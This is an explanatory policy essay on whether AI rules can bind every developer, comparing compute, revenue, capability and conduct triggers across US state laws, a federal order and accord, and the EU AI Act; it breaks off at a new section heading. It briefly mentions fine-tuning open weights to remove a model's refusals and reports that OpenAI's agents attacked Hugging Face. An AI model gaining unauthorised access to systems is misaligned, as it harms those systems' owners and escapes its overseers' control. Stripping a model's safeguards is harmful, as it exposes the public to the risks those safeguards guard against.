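# Applying the same rules to every developer of advanced AI, and defining a rogue actor

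## Who develops advanced AI, and whom the present rules bind

Advanced AI models are computer programs that can write, reason, code and interpret images. They learn these abilities from data instead of following instructions that a programmer wrote. A handful of companies build the most capable models, but start-ups, universities, foreign laboratories, volunteer groups and private individuals also build, alter and publish models. When governments began writing rules for this work in the early 2020s, they mostly had the companies building the most capable models in mind. A rule that applies to every developer has to work for both a firm with a legal department and a person with a rented server.

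### How people make and change a model

A model begins as a long list of random numbers, called weights. In training, software shows the model an example (for a language model, a stretch of text with the next word hidden), measures how wrong its guess was, and adjusts the weights slightly to make later guesses less wrong. After trillions of guesses, the weights hold whatever the model has learned. They fit in a set of files, and anyone who has the files can run, copy and change the model without the help or consent of the company that paid for the training.

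Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a much smaller set of examples, to change what it does. A hospital might fine-tune a model to summarise patient notes. Developers also use fine-tuning to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, and anyone who has the weights can use it to remove those refusals.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). For language models, a common estimate is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. Training a model with 400 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 3.6 × 10^25 operations. Fine-tuning it on 10 million tokens takes about 2.4 × 10^19, less than a millionth as many. Lawmakers favour this measure because a developer can calculate it before training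 starts and because it roughly indicates how capable and expensive a model will be.

In an open-weight release, a developer puts the weights online for anyone to download and cannot recall the copies afterward. A closed model stays on servers that its developer or a business partner controls. Users send it requests over the internet, and the developer can log those requests, refuse them or close an account.

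### The kinds of developer

The established developers are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Regulators know who they are, and each has revenue, staff and a legal address, so governments have many ways to put pressure on them.

Start-ups are harder to classify, because a new company can already have substantial resources. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported that Jeff Dean, until then Google's chief scientist, and three other senior Google researchers had founded Discovery Loop. The company had only seed funding, but its investors included Google's parent Alphabet, which also agreed to supply computing resources for at least the first year. A rule that exempts young firms or firms without revenue could exempt a company like this, regardless of what models it later trains.

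Foreign laboratories include Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China. According to Nolan, their open-weight models come close to the best American ones. An American regulator can't inspect these companies' offices, but it can sometimes reach their customers, chip supply or American subsidiaries.

Universities train and modify models for research, often on computing time granted by others. A university has a legal address and an administration, but a professor and a few students may decide whether to publish a model. Volunteers in several countries may also pool chips, data and code in a shared project without forming a legal entity, which leaves nobody who can sign a form or receive a fine on the group's behalf.

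Individuals mostly download the weights of models that others have published, fine-tune them and upload the result, sometimes under a pseudonym. Training the finished model may have taken 10^25 operations or more, of which the individual contributed a tiny fraction. These individuals, and the groups without a legal entity, are unaffiliated developers, meaning that no company or university backs their work.

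People who hold stolen weights have trained nothing, yet they can do everything to the model that its developer can. So far governments have treated theft more as a security issue than as an AI regulation issue. Business Today's *Nvidia chip row effect?* describes a declaration under Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on AI supply chains. In it, the United States and partner countries promised stronger safeguards against the theft or illicit transfer of sensitive AI technology where it could give a military or intelligence advantage. This promise is between governments and leaves open what duties, if any, fall on someone who ends up with a copy.

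### Four meanings of "the same rules"

With developers this different, a demand to treat them all alike can mean at least four things.

- *The same duty for the same act.* Everyone who publishes a model's weights, for instance, must first test the model for dangerous abilities.
- *The same trigger.* The same fact brings everyone under the rule, whether that fact is training compute, revenue, a tested capability or an act.
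- *The same penalty.* Everyone who breaks the rule faces the same sanction.
- *The same chance of being caught.* A breach by a student is as likely to come to light as a breach by Google.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, now before the US Congress, in September 2026. As The Standard summarises the House version, it would pause work on any AI system trained with at least 10^25 operations until a new federal department had staff and safety rules in place. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system. Read literally, the bill puts a company and a hobbyist under the same duty at the same threshold. The hypothetical 400-billion-weight model above exceeds that threshold, so a person who downloaded it and fine-tuned it for an afternoon would break the pause, just as its maker would by training a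 successor of equal size.

The penalties differ, however. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, while companies could face what the bill, according to ExecutiveGov, calls a "corporate death penalty". Some difference is unavoidable, since no court can imprison a company. Even identical penalties would have unequal effects, because a million-dollar fine would ruin a student but barely affect Google's finances.

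The chance of being caught differs far more. In training, an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, manages about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. At that rate, the full training run takes about 25 million chip-hours, or 10,000 chips running for more than three months, and someone has to sell, house and power those chips. The fine-tuning run takes about 17 chip-hours. A regulator might find the large run through purchase orders and electricity contracts, but would probably learn of the small one only if its developer published the result. Legislators can set equal duties, triggers and penalties, but they can't guarantee an equal chance of detection, which depends on budgets and evidence.

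The bill is far from becoming law. Both versions went to committee, and both will lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it passes them first. Some states already have binding statutes, such as California's SB 53, but the federal government's measures for frontier models are almost entirely voluntary.

### The June order

The federal government's testing of unreleased models began before the order that made it prominent. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) announced agreements in May 2026 to evaluate models before their public release. The agreements are with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*.

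On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave officials 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and a voluntary framework for developers. The process includes a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. Under the framework, a developer may ask the government whether a model under development meets the designation. It may also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and may work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

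The 30 days end when the model is released to trusted partners, which may be well before its public release. Unusually, the designation depends only on what a model can do in cyber operations, not on compute, revenue or company size, so on paper a two-person start-up's model could qualify as readily as OpenAI's. But the benchmark is classified, so a developer who is not part of the discussions cannot know where the threshold is.

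Developers did not sign the order and do not have to take part. Under Section 3, it cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Ropes & Gray, nevertheless stresses how much machinery the order creates for something "voluntary in form". The alert also describes the order as the administration's first direct engagement with evaluating models before deployment, which overlooks the CAISI agreements made a month earlier.

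Officials presented the finished framework at the White House on 4 August to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. The companies agreed to it, and the administration said it did not plan to publish it, so outsiders know its contents only through leaks. According to Nolan, the framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose national-security risks, though one of her sources said officials had not clearly defined either condition. Open-weight models apparently fall outside it. During the review, the developer would reportedly keep the model in a high-security environment and limit its own employees' access to it.

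In September, 28 organisations, from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right, asked the president to release the framework's text. *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that a framework only the largest companies have seen "may unduly influence market structure" and entrench those companies' models. The signatories accept that some parts may need to stay secret. Their complaint has force even though the process is optional, because a small laboratory can't volunteer for a procedure whose terms it has never read.

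So a developer that stays out breaks no law, but it may still face pressure to take part. Customers may come to prefer models that the government has reviewed, as the smaller laboratories in Nolan's article fear. TechTarget notes that participation may be an unofficial requirement for businesses with federal contracts. The most direct pressure is the threat of export controls. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the administration imposed such controls on a leading AI company earlier in 2026, and Emil Michael, a senior official on its AI task force, has said it would likely do so again to a company that does not "cooperate". Cato objects that no statute or published criterion limits this power. All of these pressures work only on a developer with customers, federal contracts or foreign sales to lose, and a pseudonymous individual who posts a modified model may have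 none of these.

Section 4 of the order applies to everybody. In it, the president directed the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting "anyone who utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer without authorization" under existing laws on identity fraud, computer crime and wire fraud. The section creates no new offence and does not cover building or publishing a model. But as a rule about conduct, it comes closer than anything in Section 3 to imposing the same duty for the same act, because it applies whether the intruder works for a laboratory or alone.

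### The Accord of 29 September

The White House Accord and the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" are the same agreement, though commentators sometimes refer to them as two. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* gives the full title of the single page that Trump and six executives signed on 29 September 2026 as "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The phrase "Super Intelligence" reflects an executive order of the same day that, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official use.

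The six signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) relays reports that Zuckerberg proposed the idea at a state dinner and then wrote the draft. Microsoft's Satya Nadella, Amazon's Jeff Bezos, AMD's Lisa Su and two Palantir executives attended the White House meeting but did not sign. Microsoft is a party to the CAISI testing agreements but not to the Accord, so a drafter cannot assume that a company in one voluntary agreement has joined another.

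Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), another law firm's alert, sets out the commitments. Each company commits to internal controls that monitor its models for cyber, biological and chemical risks during training and deployment, and that keep the models from hacking into systems or gaining unintended access. An internal team checks that the controls work and fixes any problems. An independent external auditor also assesses the controls, and both report to a committee of independent board members. The signatories will also meet regularly to set standards, and it may make sense "over time" to turn the steps into law.

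These commitments assume that the developer is a company. A lone developer could adopt some internal controls, such as testing a model before uploading it, but has no second team to check the tests, probably no money for an auditor, and no board. Extending the Accord's text to all developers would therefore give unaffiliated ones duties they cannot carry out. The signatories declare that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" and do not mention individuals. Crowell & Moring note that the Accord purports to represent everyone "training and deploying frontier models", a far larger group than six firms, and that it is not yet clear whether the deployers will adopt it.

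In the Biden White House's earlier *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), companies recognised that responsibilities vary with an actor's role in developing a system. The Accord's six signatories are all American, whereas at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 the UK government secured safety commitments from 16 companies, including Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates.

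The Accord does not bind developers that did not sign it, and little in it can be enforced against those that did. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the document as voluntary, and Trump called it "morally binding". The Cato Institute adds that no agency is responsible for judging compliance and that no threshold defines a failure. Signing might increase a company's legal exposure. The Federal Trade Commission has long pursued firms that broke their published privacy promises, on the ground that doing so deceives consumers. It could try the same argument here, though a single page of general commitments may be too vague to support a case.

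The administration has since set deadlines for the same six companies. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials met the signatories on 3 December, with SpaceX now standing in for xAI. By 31 December 2026 the companies are to form their internal teams, hire their auditors and announce how they will implement the controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards, and they "will aim" to have held a board committee meeting. If Congress later writes the resulting standards into law, every other developer will have to follow rules designed by six of its largest competitors.

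### Definition, reach and enforcement

Turning arrangements like these into a rule for all developers first requires deciding whom the rule covers. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May that Washington and Beijing would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models from terrorists and "other rogue actors". Officials can agree on that phrase because it is vague. It might cover a criminal with stolen weights, a laboratory that publishes a powerful model against its government's wishes, or a hobbyist who strips out a model's safeguards and harms nobody. "Rogue" also does not mean "unaffiliated", since the agents that attacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face in July belonged to OpenAI.

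National rules also have limited reach. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), a diplomatic statement of 10 November, rests on the premise that frontier models cross borders in their development, deployment and impact, and that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. An American statute binds a laboratory in Hangzhou only to the extent that the laboratory needs something from America. Publishing a model's weights makes the problem worse, because a duty on the original developer does not restrain people who already have copies.

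Enforcement remains difficult even when the definition is clear and the developer lives within the country. Inspectors need an address, auditors need a client, and regulators can collect a fine only if the developer has assets. An unaffiliated developer may offer none of these, and may have done the work in 17 chip-hours on a rented machine. Section 4 is the only part of the June order or the Accord that applies to such a person, and prosecutors can use it only once there is a computer crime to charge.

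## Choosing what brings a developer under the rule

The trigger in Section 4 of the June order is an act. State laws for frontier models instead apply to developers whose training runs exceed a set number of operations, with heavier duties for those whose revenue exceeds a set sum. Most developers fall far below both thresholds.

California's law, SB 53, lists useful questions to ask about a trigger. It requires the California Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year and make its first recommendations by 1 January 2027. The department must consider how early people can tell whether a definition covers them (ideally before they start training), how easily they can tell, and whether anyone other than the developer can verify the answer. A legislator who wants to bind every developer must also ask which dangerous developers a trigger misses and which harmless ones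 it covers.

### Training compute

Training compute is usually estimated as 6 × N × D, where N is the number of weights (also called parameters) and D is the number of training tokens. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per weight, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes roughly four more, which brings the total to about six operations per weight per token.

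Many recent models use only some of their weights for any one token, and for these N stands for the active weights alone. Suppose a developer trains a model with 49 billion active weights on 30 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.9 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^13) ≈ 8.8 × 10^24 operations

The result is just under the EU's threshold of 10^25 and less than a tenth of the 10^26 in American laws. If the model has a trillion weights in total, mistakenly using all of them as N would give 1.8 × 10^26, which is above both thresholds. On H100 chips working at the rate given earlier, the run takes about 6.1 million chip-hours, or roughly $12 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. A run of 10^26 operations would cost about $140 million at the same price.

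With a compute threshold, developers can tell early whether the rule will cover them, but outsiders have more trouble determining this. A cloud provider knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, but not whether the customer used those hours on one model or ten.

A model's total training compute also depends on what counts as training. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, lists questions about this that a compute rule has to settle. When lawmakers first proposed compute thresholds, developers used about 99% of training compute for pretraining, the long first stage of next-token prediction. By July 2025, industry observers put the share used in later stages, called post-training, at 10 to 20%. Suppose the 8.8 × 10^24 operations above cover only pretraining. If post-training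 makes up 10% of the total, the total is 9.8 × 10^24, which is under the EU's threshold. If it makes up 20%, the total rises to 1.1 × 10^25 and exceeds the threshold.

Developers also train models on text written by other models. Running a model takes about two operations per active weight per token, so producing 10 trillion tokens with a 400-billion-weight model takes about 8 × 10^24 operations, nearly as many as the whole pretraining run in the example. A rule has to specify whether those operations count, and whether a run that crashed and restarted from a saved copy counts twice.

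SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good answers) or other material modification by the developer, according to the copy of the statute in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The definition does not mention synthetic data or abandoned runs. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that states could adopt different counting rules, so that a law covers a model in one state but not in its neighbour. They also expect some developers to aim for a total just below the threshold, which would draw regulators into auditing training practices.

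Compute is also a weaker guide to a model's abilities than it was when legislators chose it. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained through reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. It did better on many tasks when given more time to do so, and its smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it unlikely that o1-mini or its successor o3-mini came near 10^26 operations. A broad definition of training can include the reinforcement learning, but not the computing a model uses while answering, because that happens after training and varies from one question to the next.

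A fixed compute threshold also covers more models as chips get cheaper. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites analysts' projections that about 30 models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, compared with a handful today. Ball and Ramakrishnan see this as a flaw because it would spread a small staff of regulators over many models that are no longer the most dangerous. It is partly an advantage for someone trying to reach every developer, because smaller firms come under the rule without an amendment.

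### The thresholds in law and in draft

SB 53 divides developers into two tiers. Anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or has started a run meant to exceed that number, is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer must publish a short report with each new frontier model, listing a website, a contact method, and the model's release date, languages, output types, intended uses and any general restrictions. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk.

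A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. It must also write, publish and follow a safety framework, summarise its risk assessments for each model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models it uses internally.

The bill relied on compute alone until July 2025, when the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added a revenue threshold of $100 million. The committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a July hearing, explains that the threshold was added "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". Its second *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), for a hearing on 11 September, lists the increase to $500 million among changes made "to address opposition concerns" and gives no reason for that figure. The September amendments also created the lower tier.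 Under the July version, a developer with less than $100 million in revenue would have had no duties, however large its model. The final law gives such a developer light duties, though by the committee's account the law's civil penalty applies only to large frontier developers.

New York started with a stricter test. The original Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in the New York State Senate's text, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of compute. It also covered smaller models distilled from these, meaning trained on the larger models' outputs to gain similar abilities, if the smaller model's own compute cost more than $5 million. At $2 a chip-hour, $5 million pays for about 3.6 × 10^24 operations, so the act could have covered models that took well under 10^25 operations.

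According to the summary on the legal-news site JD Supra, a "large developer" was one that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for frontier models. The definition exempted universities doing academic research.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 with an agreement to narrow it, after what Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, describes as pressure from the technology industry. In March 2026, an amendment replaced the compute-spending test for large developers with California's threshold of $500 million in revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the amended act defines a frontier model by the threshold of 10^26 operations alone,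 and companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models are not frontier developers.

Illinois used the same two figures in SB 315 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*). It also added an annual independent audit for large frontier developers (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect set a national standard. According to Crowell & Moring, the laws apply to any developer whose frontier model is accessible to users in those states, including companies outside the United States.

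The EU's AI Act sets a training threshold one-tenth of California's and has more ways to cover models that fall below it. The California committee quotes a description of the Act by the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, an expert group that Governor Gavin Newsom convened. By default, the EU treats a model trained with 10^25 operations as posing systemic risk. Its regulator may also consider the number of weights, the size of the data set, the cost and energy of training, test results, and market reach, measured partly by whether the model has 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can also alert the regulator to models that don't meet the numerical criteria. The EU could therefore designate the 49-billion-weight model even though its 8.8 × 10^24 training operations fall below the threshold, whereas California's legislature would have to change the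 law first.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, sets a revenue minimum even for the lower tier. It defines a frontier developer as an "entity" that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had more than $50 million in revenue the year before. SB 53 uses "person" instead of "entity", but a lone developer with no revenue would fall outside the draft under either term. The draft also contains a section on the "federalization" of state laws on model development. If Congress displaced those laws and kept the $50 million minimum, a start-up without revenue would lose even the light duties it now has in California.

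| Law or proposal | Basic coverage | Heavier duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue of $500 million | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million | Takes effect 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
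| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations by default, or designation on other criteria | No separate revenue tier | In force |
| Federal discussion draft | More than 10^26 operations and revenue above $50 million | Revenue above $500 million | Draft of 2 June 2026 |

Joining two thresholds with "and" or "or" changes which models a rule covers. New York's original act joined operations and cost with "and", so a model trained with more than 10^26 operations would no longer have been covered once training at that scale cost less than $100 million. A separate bill from the Illinois General Assembly joins the same two figures with "or", so a model above 10^26 operations stays covered however cheap training becomes, and a model that costs more than $100 million is covered even if it uses fewer operations.

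### The size of the company

Revenue is easy to verify because companies keep accounts, which auditors and tax offices check. A developer also knows on 1 January which tier it will be in for the year. But revenue measures past sales, and a well-funded laboratory such as Discovery Loop could train a powerful model before it sells anything.

The Working Group advised against thresholds based on general company characteristics. Such thresholds may miss small developers of influential and risky models (its example is DeepSeek), and they may catch huge companies in other industries that are only trying out AI. SB 53 avoids the second problem by applying its revenue test only to developers that have passed 10^26 operations, so a supermarket chain with a modest chatbot has no duties under the law.

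Ball and Ramakrishnan propose measuring what a company spends on AI instead. In their sample text, a "covered frontier developer" is an individual or entity that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. This would exclude a supermarket chain but cover a well-funded start-up even before its first sale. A start-up that trains on an investor's chips for free may have spent very little, so the definition would also need to count the value of free resources.

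They first argue for making the company the trigger by comparing frontier AI to banking. American law regulates medicines product by product, because a drug takes years to develop and does not change after it leaves the factory. Banks and insurers change their products constantly, and a failure inside the firm can make a safe product dangerous overnight, so the law regulates much of their business firm by firm. In their view, frontier AI is similar, because developers keep altering their models, connecting them to new tools and running several together. Under a rule about "a model", regulators must decide where one model ends and the next begins. A company-based rule can instead require a firm to regularly disclose any new capabilities it finds in its systems.

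They also argue that some of the gravest risks lie outside any single model. A company might guard a valuable algorithm badly and lose it to a foreign government, fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems, or quietly abolish an internal check. Dozens of small models working together might be more dangerous than one large model, even though none of them meets a compute threshold. A duty on the firm can cover all of these risks. A high spending threshold leaves start-ups alone and focuses regulators' attention on the few firms at the frontier (five to ten in the United States, by their count).

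The obvious way to avoid such a rule is to split a company into pieces that each spend less than the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts already disregard sham structures in corporate, labour and banking law, and that with so few firms involved, any trick would be easy to notice. But this defence depends on good drafting. SB 53 counts the revenue of anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controller with it, "directly or indirectly". The federal draft defines an affiliate only in terms of control "through an intermediary". Read literally, that excludes a parent company that owns its laboratory directly, and the laboratory could then report little revenue of its own.

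Ball and Ramakrishnan concede a more serious weakness. If dangerous capabilities spread to many developers behind the frontier, a rule for the largest firms will not be enough, and they admit they have no very good answer for the rest. Strict limits on who may possess or use capable models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close cooperation between governments. They favour investing heavily in making critical infrastructure harder to attack. They do not offer their proposal as a rule for every developer, so a legislator who adopts it still has to decide what rules should apply to the others.

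### Tested capability

A capability trigger depends on what a model can do, for example whether it can find and exploit a flaw in a bank's software without help. The June order uses one based on a classified measure of cyber capabilities. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, the nonprofit's August 2026 proposal for federal legislation, would instead begin with a compute threshold of 10^26 operations plus at least $100 million in training spending over the past year. It calls compute an imperfect proxy because better algorithms may eventually let models with less compute match today's best. ARI wants the regulator to replace compute in time with a definition based on capabilities, with technical help from CAISI.

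This trigger is tied most closely to the danger but gives developers the least warning. Developers cannot test a model before it exists, so they may start training without knowing which duties will apply at the end. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that dangerous properties may emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure.

A score also depends on the tester's effort. The same model may do better with more time to think, better software tools or several copies working together, so a test that lacks these can make it look safer than it is. Outside evaluators need access to the model to check the result. If the developer keeps the weights private, they can get access only by agreement or legal order. Anyone can test an open-weight model, but by then copies are already in circulation.

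Ball and Ramakrishnan's sharpest objection is that if finding a dangerous capability brings new duties, developers have a reason not to look for one. The public currently relies on developers to look. A legislator can reduce the problem by requiring the test on other grounds, such as the size of the training run or the decision to publish. The result then determines which safeguards apply, and skipping the test is itself a breach.

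The developer of an obscure model may escape the rule because evaluators never notice the model and so never test it. False alarms are also likely, since a model built to find flaws so that engineers can fix them may score as high on a cyber test as one built for attack. Because many measures are possible, a legislator has to name the capability, the test and the passing score, or name the official who will, as the June order does.

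### Conduct

A conduct trigger attaches duties to an act, such as publishing weights, selling access to a model, removing its safeguards or breaking into a network. People generally know what they are about to do, so they can tell in advance whether the rule applies, and it applies regardless of how much they earn or spend. A regulator can see publication and sales, but usually learns of private acts only through a leak or the damage they cause.

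A list of public acts leaves out a laboratory that trains a dangerous model and uses it only internally. SB 53 addresses this by requiring reports on internal use, but only from large frontier developers. A legislator could also add internal use to the list, but would then need a way to find out about it.

Rules of this kind can also become far too broad. Ball and Ramakrishnan's main example is Texas's HB 1709, which legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that make decisions with a "material impact" on people's access to jobs, loans and other services, and it defined a decision so broadly that it could include the small steps leading up to one. An employer who advertised a vacancy on social media might have had to assess the algorithm that chose who saw the advertisement. (The employer in their example is a small business,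 which they say the bill exempted, but the reasoning holds for a larger one.) The bill regulated the use of AI, not its development, but a development rule that applied to everyone who "modifies a model" would also be too broad, since it would cover thousands of people who fine-tune small models for translation or games.

The more harmful an act is, the more broadly a legislator can safely define it. Breaking into a hospital's computers is wrong whoever does it and whatever software they use, so a rule against it needs no threshold. Publishing a model's weights is usually harmless and often useful, so a duty triggered by publication needs a second condition, such as the model having a capability that makes publication dangerous.

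### Four developers under each trigger

Four invented developers show how much the choice matters. Alder is an established company that has $4 billion in revenue and spends $3 billion a year on AI. It trained a closed model with 2 × 10^26 operations. Birch is a start-up with no revenue that plans to spend $1.2 billion this year. It has trained a model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations and so far uses it only internally. Cedar is an eight-person laboratory with $3 million in revenue. It trained the 49-billion-weight model from the earlier example and put the weights online. Dana is an individual who downloaded Cedar's model, fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens to remove its refusals and uploaded the result. Her fine-tuning took about 3 × 10^18 operations.

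Suppose that all four models would cross the same threshold in a test of dangerous cyber capabilities, and that the conduct rule applies to anyone who publishes the weights of such a model.

| Developer | Compute above 10^25 | Compute above 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million | AI spending above $1 billion | Dangerous capability | Publishing weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
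| Birch | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, once someone tests the model | No |
| Cedar | No | No | No | No | Yes, once someone tests the model | Yes |
| Dana | No | No | No | No | Yes, if someone tests her version | Yes |

SB 53 would put Alder in the upper tier and Birch in the lower one. Birch's model is as dangerous as Alder's, but under the federal draft Birch would have no duties as a frontier developer because it has not yet sold anything. ARI's test would cover Birch if it spent at least $100 million of its budget on training. Cedar and Dana fall outside all of these, and only the EU's additional criteria might cover Cedar.

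Adding Cedar's operations to Dana's doesn't change the result here, because the total is still about 8.8 × 10^24. If the original model were larger, the result would depend on whether the rule counts the first developer's compute toward the second developer's total.

### A rule that follows the danger

The argument for covering Cedar and Dana is based on the harm their models could do. A hospital that loses its computers in an attack is no better off because the model used came from eight people with $3 million in revenue. If a rule is meant to prevent such harm, and a small developer's model can cause as much of it as a large one's, the developer's size is a poor reason for an exemption. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he similarly warned that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller specialised models might be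 as dangerous or more so. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same 10^26 threshold. In its findings, the legislature conceded that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

A training run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million at $2 a chip-hour, and a firm that can pay for it can pay for an audit. The usual objection, that small developers cannot bear the cost of the rules, is therefore weak for developers above that level. The exceptions are developers who train on computing they don't pay for, such as a university or a start-up with donated chips, and their number will grow as prices fall.

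The reply is much stronger for Cedar. If an audit cost $1 million (an invented figure), it would take 0.2% of a $500 million company's revenue and a third of Cedar's, and Dana could not pay for it at all. But the strength of the reply depends on how expensive the duty is. The report that SB 53 requires from its lower tier might take an afternoon to write, and a legislator could ask that much of Cedar without threatening its survival. Testing for dangerous capabilities falls between the two in cost, and what a small developer would pay depends largely on whether a government laboratory or a university offered the tests free.

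Critics also suspect that established companies favour rules that burden their rivals. The California committee printed a letter from the state's Chamber of Commerce and two trade associations, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include some of the largest technology companies. The three groups asked that SB 53 focus on "model risk, not developer size", arguing that small entities such as DeepSeek can also build risky models. They also asked the legislature to free developers of responsibility for models that unaffiliated parties had substantially modified, allow 60 days to correct violations, and make penalties more proportionate. If the legislature had agreed to every request, small developers would have taken on more duties and large ones would have had fewer.

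Anthropic took the opposite position on size and also had something to gain. Its letter supported the bill, praised the exemptions for smaller companies, and acknowledged that the new requirements would formalise what Anthropic and several competitors already did. A company that already pays for a safety practice benefits when the law makes its closest rivals pay for it too. Anthropic said it supported the bill because, without such a law, competition could lead laboratories to cut back their safety programmes. This may be true even though it suits Anthropic.

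In both California and New York the heaviest duties ended up on the largest companies, so these laws are not evidence that incumbents simply write rules against newcomers. The lobbying that Andrews describes made New York's law lighter. A company's motive also does not settle whether its argument is right. The Working Group, whose leaders came from two universities and a think tank, cited DeepSeek to make the same point as the trade associations. It is more useful to ask who would pay for each new duty, and whether its supporters would accept it for their own models on the same terms.

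The finding that capability now comes from more than pretraining undermines any rule that relies on compute alone, which supports Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument. It does less to show that small developers are dangerous, because their main examples of small but capable models, o1-mini and o3-mini, came from OpenAI, which a company-based rule would cover anyway. The case for applying the rule to Cedar depends on whether a small laboratory can use the same methods to catch up. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that DeepSeek had reproduced the o1 approach by mid-2025, and distillation is another cheap way to catch up. Dana doesn't need either method because she starts with a finished model.

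A legislator can combine several triggers. The law could require developers to notify the regulator and test a model if its training compute will exceed a fairly low threshold, because compute is the only measure of a model that a developer knows before training. Developers below the threshold could have to run the same test if they publish the model's weights. The test result would determine the safeguards, and the developer's revenue or AI spending would determine how much paperwork and outside auditing it must pay for. Ball and Ramakrishnan regard a mixture of model-based triggers and company-wide duties as a sensible intermediate step.

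Under such a rule, Alder and Birch would have to test their models before using them, and Cedar would have to test before publishing. Dana would also have to test her modified version or rely on someone else's test. If she had removed the refusals and kept the model to herself, the rule would not apply to her until she used the model to commit a crime.

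## Deciding who the developer is when several people make a model

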